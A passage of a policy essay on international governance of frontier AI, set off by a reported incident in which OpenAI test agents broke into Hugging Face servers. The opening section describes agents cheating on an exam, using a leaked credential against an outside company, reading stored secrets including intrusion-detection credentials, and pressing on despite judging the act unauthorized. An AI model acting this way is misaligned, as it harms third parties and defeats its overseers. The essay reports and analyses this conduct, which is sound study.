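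Descriptions of the damage vary too. OpenAI's summary mentions "dozens" of Hugging Face servers, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives the exact figure, 41, from the company's technical report. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories. They read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own network, including credentials for its intrusion detection tool.

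The agents were trying to cheat on the exam. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they had concluded from the exam's public code that the grader would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

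One agent reasoned that attacking an outside company with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized", but continued. A different agent paused over running unauthorised code until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing and exploiting their surroundings, which may have taught them to do it.

People had several chances to stop the incident. An internal team saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. The team that rebuilt Artifactory in July did not know what the message board meant. OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented" in its first disclosure and now describes it as a warning shot. In the weeks after that disclosure, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also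 hacked real systems during tests.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement at the United Nations. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) refers to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission. Its signers make three requests:

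- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before they deploy a model and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a threshold of ability.

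The list at launch had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya also signed. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not.

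The statement is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement creates no agency, defines no thresholds and sets up no compulsory testing. It asks companies to accept "mandatory" tests, but most of the leaders who signed it govern countries with no leading AI developer. The European Commission's signature matters more, because the EU's AI Act already requires the makers of the largest models sold in Europe to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

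The first request, for testing before deployment, would also not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that helped prompt it, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The break-in happened during a test, so a government that requires more tests of hacking ability also needs rules about where companies may run them. Companies could follow such rules without solving alignment, for example by running the tests on machines with no network connection.

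The third request is the most ambitious. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The atomic agency can measure plutonium in kilograms, but an AI agency that acted on capability thresholds would need tests that rival governments accept, and the disputes over perplexity show that such tests are far off. Verifying limits on chips or computing power would be a more realistic first task.

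Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026) dates the two leaders' follow-up online meeting to 28 October. Leaders from 31 countries took part. Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports that experts from interested states will now study ways to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. More countries are taking part, but so far they have agreed only to these studies and discussions.

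### Washington, Beijing and six companies

On 20 September, economic officials from the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, were preparing for a meeting of their presidents and discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that they pledged further talks on AI safety. On 19 September, President Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry.

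Neither newspaper describes a first session, so the two governments appear to have agreed to a dialogue but not begun it. The difference matters because an earlier attempt did not continue past one round. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and did not meet for a second round before President Biden left office.

A channel for reporting incidents places few demands on either side, since it requires no inspectors and reveals only what a government chooses to share. The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear accidents is a good precedent. The channel would matter most in a case like the one imagined earlier, in which an AI agent disables part of a rival's command network without orders.

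The Hugging Face incident shows how such a channel could fail. A government can explain an attack only if it knows that its own country's AI carried it out. OpenAI's agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but the company did not connect them to the break-in until 20 July. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, American officials called on 12 July would have denied involvement in good faith for eight days, then had to admit that the denial was false. Better monitoring of AI agents would make the channel much more useful, but the two governments can open it before that monitoring exists.

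On 29 September the White House also reached an accord with six AI companies. The accord is not international governance, because it gives other states no commitment that they could hold Washington to. It also has little legal force, so a company that withdrew would mainly risk its reputation and the administration's goodwill. The accord may improve safety inside the six companies, but companies outside it gain an advantage if they take fewer precautions.

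### The Paris Call

President Macron of France gathered governments and companies on 9 November, and the meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The declaration was open to companies as well as states, and the French presidency said it was the first of its kind to include commitments from AI companies to a coordinated international response.

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six countries among the signers: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

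ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that about fifty people took part in the meeting, including the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary. None of these four governments is among the six that signed. Their attendance shows interest but does not commit them to anything.

The signers made promises in three areas:

| Area | Promise | Who has to act |
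|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Build a common framework for testing frontier models, with attention to cyberattacks, nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control | Governments, developers and researchers |
| Evaluation | Publish the results that are not sensitive in a standard format, in one public collection | Governments, developers and researchers |
| Information | Strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and study a dedicated mechanism for cooperation | All signers |
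| Information | Open confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments |
| Responsibility | Disclose what models can do and their known risks, allow independent experts to evaluate them, and keep a way to shut them down | Developers |
| Responsibility | Clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders | Governments |

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is more specific than the Call for Control, but it is still voluntary. Government.nl lists it as a diplomatic statement, which is not a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that developers accept outside testing only "where appropriate" and that the signers set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. BetaKit finds it unclear how anyone would enforce the promises, or how much they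 can achieve without the United States and China.

The promises differ in how much they might have helped in July. OpenAI already had the power to shut a system down, and it began stopping the test runs on 19 July, the day the alert came. But it had failed to notice what its agents were doing for more than two months. Reporting serious incidents has a similar weakness, because a company can report only the incidents it has recognised, and OpenAI's staff saw several warnings without understanding them. Independent evaluators inside the company might have done better if they could see internal models as well as those about to go on sale. Protected channels for whistleblowers could also help, because some employees had noticed the strange behaviour in May.

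The promise to publish test results in one place is modest but useful. It builds on a network of government AI testing bodies that ten members, including the United States but not China, founded in 2024. A standard format would let outsiders compare models and notice when a company stopped reporting. It would also give governments practice in agreeing on what a test should measure, which they would need to do before negotiating any rule about AI abilities.

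Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents the declaration as a continuation of earlier efforts, including the Frontier Safety Commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Each company promised then to decide for itself which risks it would find intolerable. Two and a half years later, the Paris signers still had not agreed on which risks are intolerable.

### The understanding in Shenzhen

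On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans would stay involved in major military decisions. It extends Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The new understanding covers many more decisions, but may require less of the people who make them. A person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. For example, an officer with thirty seconds to approve a target chosen by an AI system is involved, but is hardly in control if nobody has time to question the system. Each government can also decide for itself which decisions count as "major".

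Neither government can check the other's compliance. An inspector would have to watch commanders at work in a crisis, which no army would allow, and a missile looks the same whether a person or a program ordered the launch. But a promise needs little checking if neither side wants to break it. In the invented example in the first section, monitoring had to catch at least 40% of cheats. If a state gained only 10 from undetected cheating, instead of 60, catching 10% would be enough.

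This makes the nuclear statement fairly stable, because few leaders want to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. They are more tempted to hand over decisions in missile defence, drone warfare and cyberattacks, where an army that waits for a person to decide may lose to one that does not. The understanding is therefore weakest in these areas, where a wider rule would matter most.

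Neither promise depends on solving alignment or requires anything of the companies that build AI. The understanding reached in Shenzhen was narrow. The two presidents agreed on a norm for their armies while their governments kept competing for the lead in the technology. The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, which Beijing condemned, took effect the same day.

### A framework within a year

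António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the Call for Control the day it launched. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that he also welcomed a brief on AI safety and loss of human control from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and urged AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel. On 23 November he asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing the risks of AI.

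A year is very little time to negotiate a framework. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened more than three years after Eisenhower proposed it, and six years of talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention ended in failure. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline. A framework that only described principles and promised more talks might be ready in time, but one that gave inspectors access to American and Chinese data centres almost certainly would not be, unless another incident frightened both governments.

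Robert Trager, who helped build several of the models of AI races discussed earlier, proposed an international standards body for AI in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026. He had worked out a version of the idea with colleagues in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Under that plan, an international organisation would set minimum standards and certify countries, rather than companies, based on whether their regulators enforce them. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from countries that failed certification, and would stop exporting AI chips and other AI inputs to them.

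The model is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines but does not inspect every aircraft. If a country's supervision falls short, other governments can keep its airlines out. The threat of losing trade enforces the rules, so even a government that doubts AI is dangerous has a selfish reason to comply.

This arrangement would ease the trade-off between transparency and security, because foreign auditors would mostly examine a regulator rather than a company's models. It would also reward countries for joining, which the declarations of autumn 2026 do not. But the plan was meant for civilian AI and would not cover armies or intelligence agencies. It also depends on large markets acting together. If the United States stayed out, the other members would have to refuse American AI products, which few of them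 could manage. Somebody also still has to write the standards. The body could start where experts broadly agree, such as on how to isolate a dangerous test, how quickly to report an incident and how to protect model weights, and leave tests of alignment until the science improves.

### The Chinese position

China did not sign either declaration, but its official position overlaps with them. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government called for AI to remain under human control, for testing and assessment of risks, and for discussions at the United Nations about an international institution. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai.

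The main difference is that China, alongside safety, insists that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and objects to "exclusive groups" that keep others from the technology. In practice, this objection extends to American controls on chips. The Call for Control includes a milder version of the demand for equal rights, asking that stronger oversight not widen the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI.

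A sceptic can reasonably see self-interest in China's support for a UN process, which moves slowly, gives China many sympathetic votes and treats the chip controls as part of the problem. But American support for export controls is self-interested too, and a proposal can be sincere even if it suits the government that makes it. The practical obstacle is that Washington sees controlling the spread of chips as a source of safety, while Beijing sees it as a reason to distrust American proposals about safety. A standards body that withheld chips from countries it had not certified would face this dispute.

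### Trust, or a substitute for action

One view of the autumn's results is that small promises lead to larger ones, because officials get to know each other, agree on terms and learn whether the other side does what it says. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, defended the Call for Control partly on these grounds, arguing that because the risks cross borders, countries have to keep finding practical ways to build common ground and involve more governments. The Cold War offers some support for this view. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial test ban less than two months later. However, both agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis, and fear from that crisis may have produced each of them separately.

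The opposing view is that declarations let leaders appear to act. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, made this case against the Call for Control in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argued that politicians are losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on. In his view, the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European law and laws against computer attacks, and by making developers liable. He thinks the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

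Spielkamp is right that governments have not used all the powers they already have. A human hacker who did what OpenAI's agents did would face prosecution, and the Alabama attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena over the incident. Governments can hold companies liable without an agreement with China. But liability works poorly when the harm is too large for any company to pay for, and a court in Brussels or Alabama cannot restrain a Chinese developer or a foreign army. Enforcing the law at home would strengthen a government's position in talks abroad, because it could then keep promises about its companies.

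The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a norm without inspectors can be worth having, even though it did not stop the Soviet programme. The promises of autumn 2026 are weaker because they forbid almost nothing. A state that joins the Paris Call and then builds a much more dangerous model has not broken its commitments, as long as it keeps testing and reporting.

The Paris signers said they would put test results in a public collection, so anyone will be able to see which companies contribute and whether they report bad results as well as good ones. The channel between Washington and Beijing will be harder to judge from outside. Its first real test will come when one government has to tell the other about an accident it could have kept secret.
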